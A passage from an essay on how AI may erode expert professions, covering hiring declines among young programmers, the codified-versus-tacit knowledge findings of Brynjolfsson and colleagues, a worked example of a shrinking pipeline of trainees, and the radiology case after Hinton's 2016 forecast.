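Mathematicians were not the first experts to lose opportunities to AI. If AI caused even part of the decline in employment among young programmers, they were losing opportunities to it by 2024, two years before a model settled a famous conjecture. The models available then were nowhere near robustly superhuman at programming, but they only had to do simple tasks well enough for a company to hire one fewer graduate.

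Sutherland's warning therefore comes late for beginners. A young economist who waits for AI to surpass the best economists, as it may be surpassing the best mathematicians, could find that employers stopped hiring research assistants years earlier. The mathematical results are a more relevant warning for established experts, because they show AI doing work that no graduate could have done. Payroll data do not yet show a comparable loss among experienced workers.

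Employment data are also slow to reflect new technology. The records in the latest Canaries study end in June 2026, a month after the unit distance result, and companies had decided on much of the recorded hiring before then. The data contain almost no information about the models that proved theorems in the autumn. A warning based on what machines can do comes sooner, but radiology shows how it can mislead people about jobs.

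Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and lectures, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice and from coworkers. Young workers' employment has grown more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while experienced workers have done better in those that depend on tacit knowledge. The researchers classify both mathematics and law as codified. However, the pattern for young workers is no longer statistically significant when the researchers control for education.

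### Losing the next generation of experts

A profession can lose its expertise without dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 400 experts with 40-year careers, so that ten retire and ten join each year. If employers halve their intake, the profession still has 350 members after ten years, but the number with less than ten years' experience has fallen from 100 to 50. If employers find after 20 years that they need more mid-career experts, they can't hire them at any salary, because nobody trained them.

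Employers have traditionally trained beginners partly because beginners are useful while they learn. A junior lawyer checks documents, and a doctoral student does tedious calculations. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, analyse this as an exchange of simple work for training. If AI does the simple work for less money, apprentices have nothing to offer in return. Each employer would still like to hire experienced people in ten years, but can hope that another employer will have trained them.

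*Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 60 young researchers in six countries. The interviewers never asked directly about job security, but interviewees raised it anyway. They saw both great potential and serious difficulties in AI. The sample is small and was not random.

AI might make up for some of this loss by teaching beginners well or by making the missing expertise unnecessary. Counting on the second would be risky in any profession that still relies on people to catch AI's mistakes. Wu points out that radiologists can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the AI is wrong. A trainee who has always seen the AI's answer first may never learn to spot its errors.

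Forecasts can cause the same shortage if young people believe them, and many of the young mathematicians who now doubt their future in the field may believe them. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, the last trainees would have finished in about 2021, and the hospitals now struggling to fill posts would have had no new radiologists to hire since then.
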